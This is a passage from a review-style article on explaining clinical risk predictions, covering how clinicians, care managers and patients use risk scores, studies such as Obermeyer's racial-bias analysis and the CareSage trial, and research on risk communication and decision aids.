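The researchers conclude that cognitive forcing mainly helped people with a high need for cognition. When the AI was wrong, the share who chose both the right ingredient and the best replacement rose from 2% to 11% in that group, and from 3% to 6% in the other. Only the first increase was statistically significant, but a rough calculation from the published standard errors suggests that the gap between the two increases could easily be due to chance. Both groups improved by similar amounts on finding the right ingredient alone.

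Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2026) make the best case for tailoring in *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Support in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*. They used the decisions of 142 people on an exercise-prescription task to train a program that chooses what help to give. Its options included a recommendation with an explanation, an explanation alone, and help on request. It chose based on the AI's uncertainty, the person's likely knowledge and their need for cognition (how much they enjoy effortful thinking).

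In two further experiments (316 and 964 participants), people made more accurate decisions with this program than with any other type of support tested. The participants were apparently members of the public, not health workers. Because the program adapted to the situation as well as the person, much of the benefit may have come from withholding uncertain advice, which hospitals could do without testing anyone's personality.

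In the training data, people with a low need for cognition rarely asked for optional help, and those with a high need asked more than twice as often. If clinicians behave the same way, some of them will almost never see explanations that are left one click away, which is where the cardiovascular staff in the earlier interview study preferred them.

### When an explanation fits what the reader already believes

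Clinicians often want explanations that match their own reasoning. Twelve of the 14 people Rahman and colleagues interviewed said that such a match would affect their trust. But Röber and colleagues warn that simple explanations matching the reader's expectations may encourage confirmation bias, the tendency to favor evidence for what one already believes.

Rahman and colleagues showed participants two patients whose deterioration a model had correctly predicted, with explanations from two methods for each. For one patient, the first method's leading factor was the vital sign that had set off the alarm, while the second method left that sign out. One senior doctor preferred the second method because "it fits with my ground truth". It is unclear from the published quotation which patient the doctor meant, but an explanation can seem right to a doctor and still omit something important.

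Tailoring explanations to what each person usually looks for could make them more likely to miss other problems. Suppose Mrs. Hadley's doctor usually looks for signs of disease and her care manager for gaps in care, so the software shows the doctor only her three admissions and the care manager only the missing visit. Both find the explanation convincing. The care manager books the visit without asking why Mrs. Hadley keeps returning to hospital, and the doctor investigates her illness without noticing that nobody has arranged to see her afterwards.

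An explanation that doesn't match a clinician's expectations can be more useful than one that does. One kidney doctor who tried AICare usually concentrated on albumin and potassium. The tool emphasized sodium and parathyroid hormone, which she said "opened up my thinking". Another distrusted AICare because it weighted a kidney marker in a way that contradicted accepted medical knowledge. The first doctor may have learned something and the second may have spotted a fault, but only because the tool showed them factors they did not expect.

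Safer tailoring would change the wording, the units or the format (text or a chart), but give every reader the same main factors. Mrs. Hadley's doctor and care manager would then both see the admissions and the missing visit, even if each considered one of the two irrelevant.

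## What does a care manager need from a risk score?

A care manager's job is to find something useful to do about a patient's high risk, so she should have more use for an explanation than most readers.

### Choosing from a list of strangers

*A Roadmap for Optimizing Asthma Care Management via Computational Approaches* (Luo and Sward, 2017) reports that almost all private American health plans offer care management. It can cost more than $5,000 per patient per year, so programs usually take only 1% to 3% of people with asthma. A model ranks the candidates, and care managers read the records of those at the top and decide whom to enroll. Unlike physicians, who see their patients regularly, care managers have often had no contact with the patient, and the record may run to hundreds of pages.

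A risk score mainly helps care managers choose which patients to contact, which is only the first of their decisions. *Feasibility-Guided Fair Adaptive Offline Reinforcement Learning for Medicaid Care Management* (2025) describes teams that decide each week whom to contact, whether to phone, visit or work through a clinician, and when to follow up.

An explanation also helps only the patients who make the list. *Using Computational Approaches to Improve Risk-Stratified Patient Management* (Luo, Stone and colleagues, 2015) cites a test in which the 10% of patients a model ranked highest included only about half of the 1% who went on to cost the most. Even if care managers had reviewed everyone in that 10% and chosen perfectly, they would have missed the other half.

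### Risk patterns and the actions they suggest

Luo and Sward argue that care managers need to see risk patterns, meaning combinations of features, as well as single risk factors. Their example is a patient who had two or more urgent care visits for asthma last year and lives at least 15 miles from their physician. A care manager could find both facts in the record, but she would have to count the visits herself and would have no way of knowing that 15 miles is a useful cutoff.

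Such a pattern is a rule-based explanation, and Luo and colleagues want software to attach a possible intervention to it. For a patient who lives far from the doctor and has trouble getting there, they suggest providing transport. An attribution chart would show the visits and the distance as separate bars, and the care manager would have to connect them herself.

The connection is still a guess for this patient. If both asthma attacks came at night, when the doctor's office was closed, a taxi would not have helped. Longer office hours might have helped. Luo and Sward point out that care managers tend to overlook such changes, although a single change can help many patients. A care manager can't extend the hours, so someone who can would also need to know about the pattern. But she can ask the patient when the attacks happened.

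Patterns are less helpful for deciding who can leave the program. Programs periodically reassess patients to free up places. A patient whose predicted risk has fallen may be stable, or she may be doing well only because someone calls her every week. To tell which, the care manager would need a prediction of her risk without the calls, which an ordinary risk model does not provide.

Both papers set out research plans, and neither tested its ideas on care managers.

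### What they look for beyond the score

*Clinician Considerations When Selecting High-Risk Patients for Care Management* (Haime et al., 2015) reports interviews with 20 pairs of primary care physicians and care managers in eastern Massachusetts. An algorithm had searched insurance claims and flagged about 5% of patients as potentially high-risk. Each pair received a list of their own flagged patients, which showed each patient's chronic conditions, past use of care and risk score, and chose who should join the care management program. Across the health system, clinicians accepted about 61% of the patients on these lists.

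All 20 pairs considered the patient's illnesses and home life. In 90% of the interviews, the pair saw a lack of support from family or friends as a reason to include someone. In 85%, the pair considered whether the patient could follow medical instructions and navigate the health system. Almost half suggested that patients who already speak up for themselves might gain little from a care manager. The pairs also asked whether a specialist clinic or a group home was already meeting the patient's needs.

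Claims data contain almost none of this. Haime and colleagues could not tell which considerations mattered most. They also did not follow the patients whom clinicians removed, so nobody knows whether the removals were right. The health system's leaders picked the participants, who may have been unusually committed to the program.

Care managers at Kaiser Permanente Northern California made similar judgments about patients they had already worked with. The 25 nurses and 10 social workers sorted 1,178 past referrals into three groups, then explained their reasons for 346 of them.

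| Care manager's judgment | Share of patients | Most common reason |
|---|---|---|
| Does not need care management | 18% | Has enough social support (51%) |
| Good candidate | 62% | Lacks support, but someone could provide it (49%) |
| Needs more than the program offers | 19% | Psychiatric illness or active substance abuse (45%) |

The patients who needed more than the program offered had been in hospital and emergency departments more often in the past year than the good candidates. A model that ranked people by past admissions would therefore tend to place these patients above the good candidates. Lack of motivation was the second most common reason for placing patients in this group (32%).

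A regression model using electronic record data distinguished good candidates from everyone else with a respectable AUC of 0.75, but it had no information on patients' motivation or on whether a relative might help. The care managers were also judging with hindsight, and the study did not check their judgments against what happened to the patients. *Social Risks and Health Care Use in Medically Complex Patients* describes the algorithm for a program that Kaiser Permanente piloted from 2017. The algorithm identified patients who had both medical need and clinical or social problems that staff might be able to address.

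Patients who would benefit from a care manager may still decline one. In *Care Coordination and Hospitalization in Older Adults*, a 2026 trial, 45 of the 96 people who answered a survey reported problems with how their care was coordinated, but only nine of those 45 accepted a care manager. People most often declined because they were already coordinating their own care. All 21 participants whom staff referred after a hospital stay or on a doctor's recommendation accepted. The numbers are small and the two groups may differ in many ways, but a recent hospital stay might be a better sign of willingness than a complaint about poor coordination.

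### Why the highest risk is not the greatest benefit

Suppose a program has one place left and two candidates. Mr. Abbott has a 40% risk of readmission. He has advanced heart failure and already sees a specialist nurse every week, so a care manager would lower his risk only to 38%. Ms. Boyd has a 20% risk, mostly because she keeps running out of her medicines. A care manager could arrange deliveries and lower her risk to 12%.

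Mr. Abbott's risk of readmission is twice Ms. Boyd's, but the program would lower hers by 8 percentage points and his by 2. If the program had 50 places, filling them with patients like her would prevent four readmissions, compared with one for patients like him.

Willingness matters too. The expected benefit of offering someone a place is

chance of accepting × (risk without the program − risk with it).

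If only one in four patients like Ms. Boyd accepted, each offer would be worth 0.25 × 8 = 2 points, the same as an offer to a patient like Mr. Abbott who was certain to accept. When a patient declined, the program could offer the place to someone else, but the care manager would already have spent time on the call.

Ranking by risk makes sense if a program lowers everyone's risk by the same proportion. If it prevented a fifth of readmissions in every group, Mr. Abbott's risk would fall by 8 percentage points and Ms. Boyd's by 4. Many programs are based on a similar assumption, according to *A Causal Machine Learning Framework for Predicting Preventable Hospital Readmissions* (2020), which also points out that low-risk patients account for most readmissions because there are so many of them.

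In *Active Redesign of a Medicaid Care Management Strategy*, DuBard and Jackson (2018) tried to predict benefit directly. Their organization, Community Care of North Carolina, covered more than 1.6 million people but could give intensive support to fewer than 1% of them at a time. They used data from 14,839 patients without a care manager to predict what six months of care would have cost for each of 23,455 patients with one, had they not had that help. They subtracted the actual cost from this prediction to estimate the saving. They then built a second model to predict the saving from a patient's earlier records, and called its output the impactability score.

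Missed prescription refills and more emergency visits than a patient's illnesses would explain predicted savings better than any diagnosis did. Even among people with heart failure, chronic lung disease and another serious condition, only about 15% scored above the program's cutoff.

DuBard and Jackson compared ways of choosing patients by taking the top 5,000 under each method and estimating how much care management saved per patient over six months.

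| Method of choosing patients | Estimated saving |
|---|---|
| Impactability score | $5,922 |
| Most emergency visits | $2,748 |
| Most hospital admissions | $2,178 |
| Highest standard risk score | $1,650 |
| Random choice | $1,470 |

Choosing people by the standard risk score saved hardly more than choosing them at random from those with a recent hospital or emergency visit.

DuBard and Jackson probably overstate the impactability score's lead over the other methods. They tested the score on the same patients whose savings they had used to build it, which gave it an advantage. They also did not assign care managers at random, and most of the comparison data came from an earlier period.

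The score's leading features, such as missed refills, give a care manager something to ask about first. But DuBard and Jackson suspect that these features stand in for deeper problems, such as poor housing or a lack of support. When care managers assessed 18,439 high-scoring patients and their families, 21% of the patients lacked transport and 23% had unstable support. The care managers learned this from interviews, because the score used only administrative data.

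### When the score predicts cost instead of need

Care managers can also misread what the score measures. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a commercial algorithm that a large academic hospital used to choose patients for extra help. It identified patients with scores above the 97th percentile for automatic enrollment and referred those above the 55th to their doctors for consideration. The algorithm was meant to find people with complex health needs, but its developers had trained it to predict the next year's medical costs.

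The researchers compared 6,079 Black patients with 43,539 White patients. At the cutoff for automatic enrollment, Black patients averaged 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients averaged 3.8. The algorithm did not use race as a feature. The gap arose because Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than White patients with the same number of illnesses, so an accurate prediction of their costs understated their needs. Their costs were probably lower because of barriers to getting care and differences in how the health system treated them.

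A standard calibration check would have missed this. Among patients in the top 5% of scores, average costs were $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for White patients, so the scores predicted costs about equally well for both groups. To estimate the effect on enrollment, Obermeyer and colleagues simulated replacing healthier White patients above the cutoff with sicker Black patients below it until the two groups were equally ill at the cutoff. Among automatically selected patients, the share who were Black rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

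They also trained new models on the hospital's own data. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the model predicted costs, and 26.7% when it predicted active chronic conditions. However, the second model still predicted illness rather than how much a care manager could help.

Human review corrected little of the bias. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black, compared with the 18.3% expected if doctors had chosen at random among patients with similar scores. Choosing those with the worst predicted health at each score level would have raised the share to 26.9%.

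An explanation of the score might not have helped. It could have shown accurately that a patient's low past spending reduced her score, and a reader who thought the score measured health would have been reassured. A plain label, such as "predicted medical costs next year", would at least have given the reader a reason to doubt the score.

Impactability scores based on savings may have a similar weakness. Obermeyer and colleagues note that care management tends to increase spending on primary care and help at home. If a care manager gets an untreated patient to a doctor, the patient's costs may rise, and a model trained on savings would count the case as a failure.

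### Predicting who will respond

Das, Chen and two colleagues address another part of the care manager's problem in the IBM paper that mentions "interpretability-impeding confounders." They wanted to predict which patients would enroll in a program and which would meet the goals set for them, such as taking their medicines correctly. Their data, from a nonprofit health network, covered 4,504 interactions with patients going home from hospital and 440 with patients in chronic care.

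Their method starts by learning which patients count as similar. If x and z are the features of two patients, written as lists of numbers, the distance between them is

d(x, z) = √[(x − z)ᵀ M (x − z)].

The matrix M sets how much each feature counts in the distance between patients. The program chooses M so that patients are close to others with the same outcome and far from those with the opposite one. If people who ignore calls seldom enroll and age makes no difference, M would give a large weight to unanswered calls and almost none to age. A 50-year-old and an 80-year-old who both answer calls would then be near neighbors.

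The program then merges the closest patients into larger and larger groups, leaving five segments for each task. It fits a separate model to each segment and picks the 20 patients closest to the segment's center as typical examples. A care manager can look at these examples and the features that carry the most weight in that segment.

By definition, all 20 examples are patients who enrolled or met their goal, so the care manager cannot compare them with similar patients who did not. The care manager may also read the feature weights as causes. In one segment, patients were more likely to meet a goal if the call came on a Tuesday, but care managers may have called easier patients on Tuesdays.

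Das and Chen report that these explanations did not reduce the model's performance. They compared a single model for all patients with two versions of their method, one trained on everyone in each segment and one trained only on the typical patients. Each table cell gives accuracy, precision and recall, in that order. Precision is the share of predicted successes that were real, and recall is the share of real successes that the model predicted.

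| Task | Single model | Segment models | Typical patients only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enroll, chronic care | 0.96, 0.95, 0.99 | 0.93, 0.95, 0.96 | 0.93, 0.95, 0.96 |
| Enroll, hospital to home | 0.96, 0.94, 1.00 | 0.74, 0.94, 0.65 | 0.74, 0.93, 0.65 |
| Meet a goal | 0.89, 0.93, 0.95 | 0.79, 0.92, 0.83 | 0.95, 0.99, 0.96 |

The claim is true of precision, which hardly fell. But for patients going home from hospital, accuracy fell from 0.96 to 0.74 and recall from 1.00 to 0.65. About 68 of every 100 such patients enrolled and either stayed in the program or finished it. The single model would identify all 68, while the explainable versions would find about 44 and miss 24. A program with only 40 places could still fill them with willing people, but those 24 would be considered last, however much they needed help.

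Training on typical patients raised the accuracy of goal predictions from 0.89 to 0.95, but the paper's counts imply that patients met about 94% of their goals, so predicting success every time would have been almost as accurate. It is also unclear how a model trained only on patients who succeeded could predict failure.

The enrollment figures may be too high for all three versions. The features listed in the paper include whether the patient enrolled and how many days it took to complete the program, which nobody knows before the first call. If the enrollment models used these features, their predictions relied partly on the outcome they were meant to predict.

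Das and Chen built a demonstration screen to help care managers decide whom to call first, but did not measure any care manager's decisions. They acknowledge that improving a model's properties is not enough to make people act on it, and call for measures that reflect how people perform real tasks.

### CareSage: a prediction followed by a nurse's call

Trials of prediction combined with outreach come closer to everyday care. *Predictive analytics and tailored interventions improve clinical outcomes in older adults* (Golas, Nikolova-Simons and colleagues, 2021) tested a system called CareSage on home care patients in Massachusetts who had an emergency call button. The team left out the costliest 5% of patients and recruited from the next 45%. They randomly assigned 370 people and analyzed 331, of whom 159 were in the CareSage group.

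Every day for six months, the model estimated each person's risk of going to an emergency department by ambulance in the next 30 days. A nurse watched the scores for the CareSage group and called anyone the model flagged. She asked about breathing, pain, bladder control and daily activities, then gave advice or arranged further help.

The model flagged 39 of the 159 patients, and the nurse assessed 34 of them. Only 11 received anything beyond assessments and advice, such as a home visit or physical therapy.

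Emergency department visits, the main outcome, were 15% lower in the CareSage group, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.29). But readmissions within 90 days were 68% lower (seven, against 24 in the control group), and emergency service callouts were 49% lower. Both differences remained significant after Golas and colleagues corrected for testing seven outcomes.

The readmission result is encouraging but hard to explain. At the control group's rate, about 16 CareSage patients would have been readmitted within 90 days, but only four were. Only 11 patients received follow-up help, so that help alone can't explain 12 fewer patients being readmitted. The nurse's repeated calls may explain the difference, or chance may have exaggerated the effect.

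Like other comparisons with usual care, the trial cannot isolate the effect of an explanation. It also cannot show whether the model identified the right people, because no group received the same calls without the model. The questionnaire gave the nurse most of what they needed to know about a patient's problems. If CareSage did help, a risk score and a good set of questions may have been enough.

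### Few recent studies have care managers as users

Studies from 2025 and 2026 focus on recommending actions. In *Reinforcement learning to prevent acute care events among Medicaid populations*, Basu, Muralidharan and colleagues (2025) describe a program that learns which interventions to suggest to care teams. It identified combinations of medical and social problems, such as breathing trouble and poor housing, or diabetes and a lack of food. They report that it could reduce acute care use compared with standard practice. *Feasibility-Guided Fair Adaptive Offline Reinforcement Learning for Medicaid Care Management* also proposes ranked recommendations, which are screened for safety before the care team makes the final decision. These recommendations resemble what Luo and Sward wanted, but a good recommendation is not evidence that explaining it would improve a care manager's choices.

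There is little research on care managers themselves. *Risk prediction tools in multiple long-term conditions management* reports interviews with British health and social care professionals and focus groups with patients and carers, but it did not focus on care managers. The HIV interviews described earlier included only one case manager. No recent study appears to have compared care managers' decisions with and without an explanation.

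Such a comparison would be much easier to run than a trial that measures patients' outcomes. A program could show the explanation for a random half of the people on its list and record whom the care managers called, what they offered and who accepted. For Mrs. Hadley, it could record whether the care manager noticed the missing visit, asked why nobody had booked it, and found a way for her to get to the appointment.

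## What do patients understand and do when their risk is explained?

Understanding a risk is seldom enough to change what patients do, though hospitals and app makers often hope it will be. Better displays can help Mrs. Hadley understand her risk, but she still has to go to the follow-up visit her care manager books.

### How to state the number

An absolute risk is the chance that something will happen to a person. A relative risk compares that chance with someone else's. Mrs. Hadley could see her 30% in any of these forms:

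| Form | What Mrs. Hadley would see |
|---|---|
| Percentage | You have a 30% chance of an unplanned return to hospital within 30 days. |
| Frequency | Of 100 patients with your predicted risk, about 30 will return within 30 days and 70 will not. |
| Relative risk | You are two and a half times as likely to return as the average patient. |
| Absolute difference | For every 100 patients, about 18 more will return at your risk level than at the average. |
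| Icon array | A grid of 100 small figures, 30 of them shaded |

The relative risk is the least informative figure for her, though it probably sounds the most alarming. Her risk would also be two and a half times the average if it were 0.5% and the average were 0.2%. *The development of a decision aid to support Hodgkin lymphoma survivors* cites evidence that people judge their risk more accurately from absolute figures.

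The same choice arises with benefits. If a visit lowered her risk from 30% to 25%, the hospital could say that it cuts the risk by a sixth or that it prevents five readmissions per 100 patients. *Interactive Machine Learning Interfaces for Disease Risk Prediction* (Ngai, Bradbury and Homm, 2026) cites a review finding that people are more likely to agree to a treatment when its benefit is given in relative terms. Relative figures may therefore help a hospital fill its clinics, but a patient deciding whether a visit is worth the trouble needs the absolute figure.

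Statements such as "30 out of 100 people like you" are often called natural frequencies. *Beyond Fracture Probability*, a 2026 article on bone fractures, reports that people consistently find them easier to understand than percentages, partly because they name a group. The words "like you" imply too much similarity, though, because the 100 patients may share little with Mrs. Hadley except the predicted risk.

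*Knowledge translation of prediction rules* restricts the term to figures that combine what a result means with how common the outcome is. Suppose the hospital labels 200 of every 1,000 patients high-risk, and 60 of those 200 and 60 of the other 800 are readmitted. A labelled patient's risk is 30% and an unlabelled patient's is 7.5%, but half of all readmissions come from the unlabelled group. A patient who hears only that she is "not high-risk" would not know this.

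Icon arrays show both the people who will have the outcome and those who won't. *How Inclusive Are Patient Decision Aids for People with Limited Health Literacy?* found them in 92 of 198 decision aids. But *Comparing the impact of an icon array versus a bar graph* reports little evidence that they work better than other charts for people who struggle with numbers or graphs. Medicaid members in the survey described earlier understood bar graphs better and preferred them.

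Other recommendations are less contentious. The standards listed in *A systematic review of risk communication in clinical trials* include stating the time period, using the same denominator throughout, describing the uncertainty, and giving both the chance that something will happen and the chance that it won't.

### Felt and actual understanding of a diabetes calculator

Ngai and colleagues tested an interactive display of a model that predicts type 2 diabetes from clinical and genetic data. The display showed a person's risk beside the population average, a chart of the features that had raised or lowered the risk, and the model's accuracy and limitations. Users could change the person's age, weight and smoking status and see how the prediction changed.

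The 15 participants were friends, relatives and classmates of the researchers, with an average age of 28. They explored a sample patient's data as if it were their own and rated their understanding of each part from 1 to 5. The researchers scored participants' actual understanding from their interview answers.

The team compared nine participants' confidence ratings with researchers' scores for their answers. Six appeared to understand the main display better than they had thought, and eight appeared to do so for the adjustable inputs. This is weak evidence that people underestimate their understanding, because the confidence ratings and answer scores aren't directly comparable and the sample was too small for a statistical test.

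Some interview participants also did not know that "T2D" meant type 2 diabetes. Others could not tell whether the percentage referred to having diabetes now or getting it later, or whether it covered ten years or a lifetime. Patients who do not know the time period cannot fully understand their risk, even if they read the chart correctly.

The calculator gave participants little reason to change their habits. One complained that it "doesn't really give you any proactive advice". Another said they had learned only that they should look into the subject further, and a third said advice about sugar or diet would have been more relevant than a slider for age. The study measured attitudes immediately afterwards and did not check whether anyone changed their habits.

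### A simpler attribution, as a chart and as text

Would an easier calculation make the reasons behind a risk clearer? Rago, Palfi and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format on User Comprehension*, compared SHAP with Occlusion-1, which resets one feature at a time to a baseline value and reports how far the prediction falls:

contribution of feature i = f(x) − f(x with feature i at its baseline).

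The model was QCancer, a British tool that estimates cancer risk from symptoms and other features. The baseline was a healthy 40-year-old non-smoker. One invented patient, a 65-year-old woman who smoked heavily, had a 31.9% predicted risk of stomach or gullet cancer. Occlusion-1 attributed 30.8 percentage points to her difficulty swallowing, 28.7 to her age, 22.1 to indigestion and 17.7 to smoking.

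Each figure is the amount her predicted risk would fall without that feature. Without the difficulty swallowing, her risk would be 31.9 − 30.8 = 1.1%. But the four figures add up to 99.3 points, about three times her predicted risk, because the features strengthen one another in the model and removing any one removes much of the risk. SHAP's figures do add up, but they can't be interpreted this simply.

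The researchers recruited 94 members of the public and 69 medical students. Everyone saw SHAP charts for two patients and Occlusion-1 explanations, as either charts or text, for two others. They rated from 0 to 10 how well they understood each explanation and how much they trusted it.

| Average rating | SHAP chart | Occlusion-1 chart | Occlusion-1 text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public, felt understanding | 5.6 | 5.5 | 6.6 |
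| Public, trust | 4.8 | 5.1 | 5.4 |
| Students, felt understanding | 6.2 | 6.8 | 6.7 |

Both groups felt they understood the text significantly better than the SHAP chart. The Occlusion-1 chart had no such clear advantage, so the benefit may have come from using words rather than from the simpler calculation. The public also trusted the text more than the SHAP chart, but the students trusted the Occlusion-1 chart more. Rago and colleagues did not test SHAP as text because they could not find a faithful way to put it into words.

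Most participants could name the most important feature, but few could pick the correct meaning of the percentages from four descriptions. The published odds imply that a typical participant succeeded between 24% and 39% of the time, depending on the group and the method, compared with 25% for guessing. Only the medical students did reliably better than chance, and only with Occlusion-1.

### A diabetes dashboard that suggests changes

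In *Directive Explanations for Monitoring the Risk of Diabetes Onset*, Bhattacharya and Stiglic (2023) built a dashboard that also recommends what to do. The software generates counterfactuals using only factors that a patient could change, and turns them into advice. For example, it recommends 30 minutes of exercise a day rather than "physical activity: moderate". It labels each change easy or difficult and estimates how much that change would reduce the risk.

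Other panels show the patient's details and overall risk, the most important risk factors according to SHAP, and the risk over time. A "patient summary" compares each measurement with the recommended range and with other patients' values.

The team first interviewed 11 health workers about a mock-up, then tested a working version online with 45 health workers and 51 people with diabetes.

| Task | Health workers correct | Patients correct |
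|---|---|---|
| Judge the risk and whether it is improving | 91% | 76% |
| Suggest ways to reduce the risk | 100% | 88% |
| Explain why the risk is high or low | 96% | 88% |
| Compare a patient with recommended ranges and other patients | 73% | 65% |

Health workers found the patient summary the most useful panel, and 78% called it always useful. They could see at a glance which measurements needed attention, and nearly all wanted to use the dashboard in consultations. In the earlier interviews, some had found the recommendations too general and wanted information about diet and medicines, which the model did not use.

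Patients rated the panel with their basic details and overall risk most useful (78%). They relied on the recommendations more than health workers did, and 69% used them when suggesting how to reduce the risk. Some liked the list for quick ideas but turned to the summary to see why a change would help.

Health workers (64%) and patients (69%) most often chose the summary as the most actionable panel. The summary depends little on the model, since a table of test results with the normal ranges marked would serve much the same purpose.

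The patients may have scored well on suggesting actions because of what they already knew. All of them had had diabetes for at least six months, and nearly half for more than ten years, so they had probably heard the usual advice many times. Although 88% gave a correct suggestion, 43% could not justify it adequately from the dashboard. Patients over 50 had the most trouble. Forty-eight of the 51 patients were positive about using the dashboard, but the study did not track what they did afterwards.

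### Does knowing the risk change behavior?

*Cardiovascular disease risk communication and prevention* (Bakhit, Fien and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 62 randomized trials in which patients or their clinicians learned the patient's risk of heart disease or stroke. People who received this information had 2.3 times the odds of judging their risk accurately. The table shows what they intended to do and what they later reported doing. An odds ratio of 1 means no difference from the comparison group, and chance could easily explain a result whose 95% confidence interval includes 1.

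| | Intention: odds ratio (interval) | Reported behavior: odds ratio (interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Stop smoking | 1.65 (0.96–2.85) | 1.00 (0.65–1.54) |
| Exercise more | 1.02 (0.86–1.21) | 1.05 (0.91–1.21) |
| Improve diet | 0.71 (0.38–1.34) | 1.50 (1.21–1.86) |
| Start or keep taking medicine | 1.21 (1.09–1.34) | 1.45 (1.00–2.11) |

Intentions predicted behavior poorly. Smokers may have been more inclined to quit, but no more of them did. More people reported eating better, even though they were no more likely to plan a better diet. Part of the mismatch arises because the results for intention and behavior came from different trials, and people may also exaggerate how well they eat.

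Measurements, which are harder to exaggerate, improved slightly. Blood pressure fell by an average of 1.7 mmHg more than in the comparison groups, cholesterol by 0.10 mmol/L more, and patients' overall risk scores by 0.27 points more. The risk information may not explain all of this improvement, because 22 of the 62 trials added other help, such as counselling, exercise sessions or follow-up appointments.

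*Effectiveness of an Intervention Aimed at Improving Information for Patients*, a 2021 trial in people at high cardiovascular risk, found no significant difference between informed patients and the comparison group. Average risk fell significantly among informed patients, from 7.65% to 7.02%, but it also fell in the comparison group, from 7.70% to 7.25%. Looking only at the informed group can make the trial seem more successful than it was.

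Telling people their risk also doesn't ensure that they remember it correctly. In *From Misperception to Prevention*, a 2026 study of 200 Hungarians, the share who judged their cardiovascular risk accurately rose from 39% to only 50.5% in the year after they received written feedback. Adding individual or group sessions made no clear difference.

French, Cameron and colleagues (2017), in *Can Communicating Personalised Disease Risk Promote Healthy Behaviour Change?*, examined nine earlier reviews covering smoking, diet, exercise and alcohol. None found strong or consistent effects on behaviour. One of the few promising results came from telling smokers their "lung age", the age of a typical healthy person whose lungs work as well as theirs. These smokers were about twice as likely to quit as those in the comparison groups.

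### Genetic risk

There is little sign that learning about a genetic risk motivates people more than learning about other risks, or that it discourages them. A genetic risk might be more motivating because it seems more personal, or discouraging because people can't change their genes.

*The impact of communicating genetic risks of disease on risk-reducing health behaviour* (Hollands, French and colleagues, 2016) combined 18 trials. Genetic risk information did not significantly change smoking, diet, exercise or motivation to change, and it did not increase depression or anxiety. The effect on diet came close to significance, but most of the trials were low quality.

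A later, larger Finnish trial, reported in *The impact of supplementing traditional risk information with polygenic risk score* (Halmesvaara, Lonna and colleagues, 2025), randomized 3,177 adults to see their ten-year risks of type 2 diabetes and heart disease calculated with or without a polygenic score. This score adds up the small effects of millions of genetic variants. Everyone also received lifestyle advice and a calculator for trying out changes.

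About 80 days later, the groups barely differed. Both scored an average of 3.51 out of 5 for eating fruit and vegetables, and the small differences in exercise and alcohol could have been due to chance. About 9% of each group had sought medical care because of their results. But 62% of participants did not complete the lifestyle survey, and 87% did not complete the one about medical care. Because both groups had the calculator and the ordinary risk estimate, the trial also can't show whether either one helped.

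Genetic information may work better when the recommended action is simple. *Consumer Health Informatics to Advance Precision Prevention* describes a trial of personal genetic risk information about melanoma with 948 participants. The information did not reduce their exposure to ultraviolet light over a year, but it cut the risk of sunburn by 28% and led women to examine their skin more thoroughly. A Japanese study of genetic stroke risk in more than 2,000 workers has yet to report its effect on behavior, according to *Study Profile of the Iwate PGS Assessment and Risk Communication (PARC) Study*.

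### What has to accompany the number

To change their behavior, people seem to need to believe that they are at risk, that the change would reduce the risk, and that they can make the change. French and colleagues call the last two beliefs response efficacy and self-efficacy. They cite a review of general health warnings in which messages that made people feel more at risk changed behavior by an average of 0.23 standard deviations. When the messages also strengthened response efficacy and self-efficacy, the effect was 0.45. Few trials of personal risk information had tried to strengthen either belief.

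Practical help also matters, and the results for medicine and exercise in Bakhit and colleagues' review fit this explanation. A patient who decides to take a statin can leave the consultation with a prescription and return for a blood test, while one who decides to exercise has to find the time, place and energy every week, usually with nobody checking. Bakhit and colleagues suggest that people prefer tablets to harder lifestyle changes.

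For Mrs. Hadley, this would mean a definite appointment, a way to get there and a call from the care manager the day before. She should also hear why a doctor thinks the visit is worthwhile, for example to check her medicines. The reviews do not separate the effects of a plan, practical help and follow-up, so they don't show which matters most. But they give a hospital little reason to expect much from sending her only the 30% risk figure.

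### Sharing a decision about knee surgery

Some predictions are meant to help patients choose between options rather than change their habits. In shared decision-making, a clinician explains the options and the patient explains what matters to them. Knee replacement for osteoarthritis suits this approach because it relieves many people's pain but leaves about one in five without a worthwhile improvement.

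*Comparison of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Patient Decision Aid vs Educational Material* (Jayakumar, Moore and colleagues, 2021) tested a decision aid with three parts. The first explains the disease and its treatments. The second asks how much pain relief the patient wants, how ready they are for a long recovery and how much surgical risk they would accept. The third predicts the patient's chances of improvement and complications after surgery. Patients and surgeons looked at the predictions before discussing them together.

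The trial randomly assigned patients at a Texas clinic to the full aid or to its educational part alone, and analyzed 129 of them. A second trial by Jayakumar, Rathouz and colleagues (2025), *Shared decision making using digital twins in knee osteoarthritis care*, analyzed 201 patients. Decision quality and knee health are scored from 0 to 100, and higher scores are better.

| | 2021: full aid | 2021: education only | 2025: full aid | 2025: education only |
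|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision quality | 68.9 | 48.8 | 84.4 | 71.4 |
| Knee health at last follow-up | 50.7 | 42.8 | 69.5 | 47.0 |
| Had knee replacement | 23% | 12% | 25% | 15% |

Decision quality improved by a statistically significant amount in both trials. In the second trial, patients who used the full aid also had less regret after six to nine months, and 91% received the treatment they preferred, compared with 76% of the comparison group. Consultations took about two minutes longer and rates of surgery were higher, but chance could explain both differences.

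The decision-quality score reflects whether patients said they had been offered a choice, discussed the pros and cons and been asked what they wanted. The full aid covers these same topics, so a higher score shows that the conversation took place, not that the patient chose the better treatment.

The 22-point difference in knee health in the 2025 trial is hard to explain. Only about ten more patients per 100 had surgery with the full aid, so even if each operation added 50 points, surgery would raise the group's average by only about 5. Jayakumar and colleagues suggest that the aid made patients more engaged and more likely to follow their treatment plans. But patients rated their own knees and knew which version they had used. The first trial also found an advantage of only 5 points after allowing for differences between the groups at the start. Another team's decision aid with personal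 predictions improved decision quality in one trial, but made little difference to regret, satisfaction or quality of life in the next.

These trials support giving patients a prediction together with questions about their preferences and time to talk. They can't show how much the prediction contributed, because no group received everything except the prediction.

### How explanations can harm patients

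Explanations can give patients **false reassurance**. Ngai and colleagues point out that people who see a risk shown in green may stop reading, although a low risk is not zero. The Occlusion-1 explanation of the cancer prediction is more dangerous. It attributes 22 points of the woman's risk to indigestion, so a patient could conclude that an antacid would make her safer. The antacid might remove the symptom, but it would leave any cancer untreated and could delay the diagnosis.

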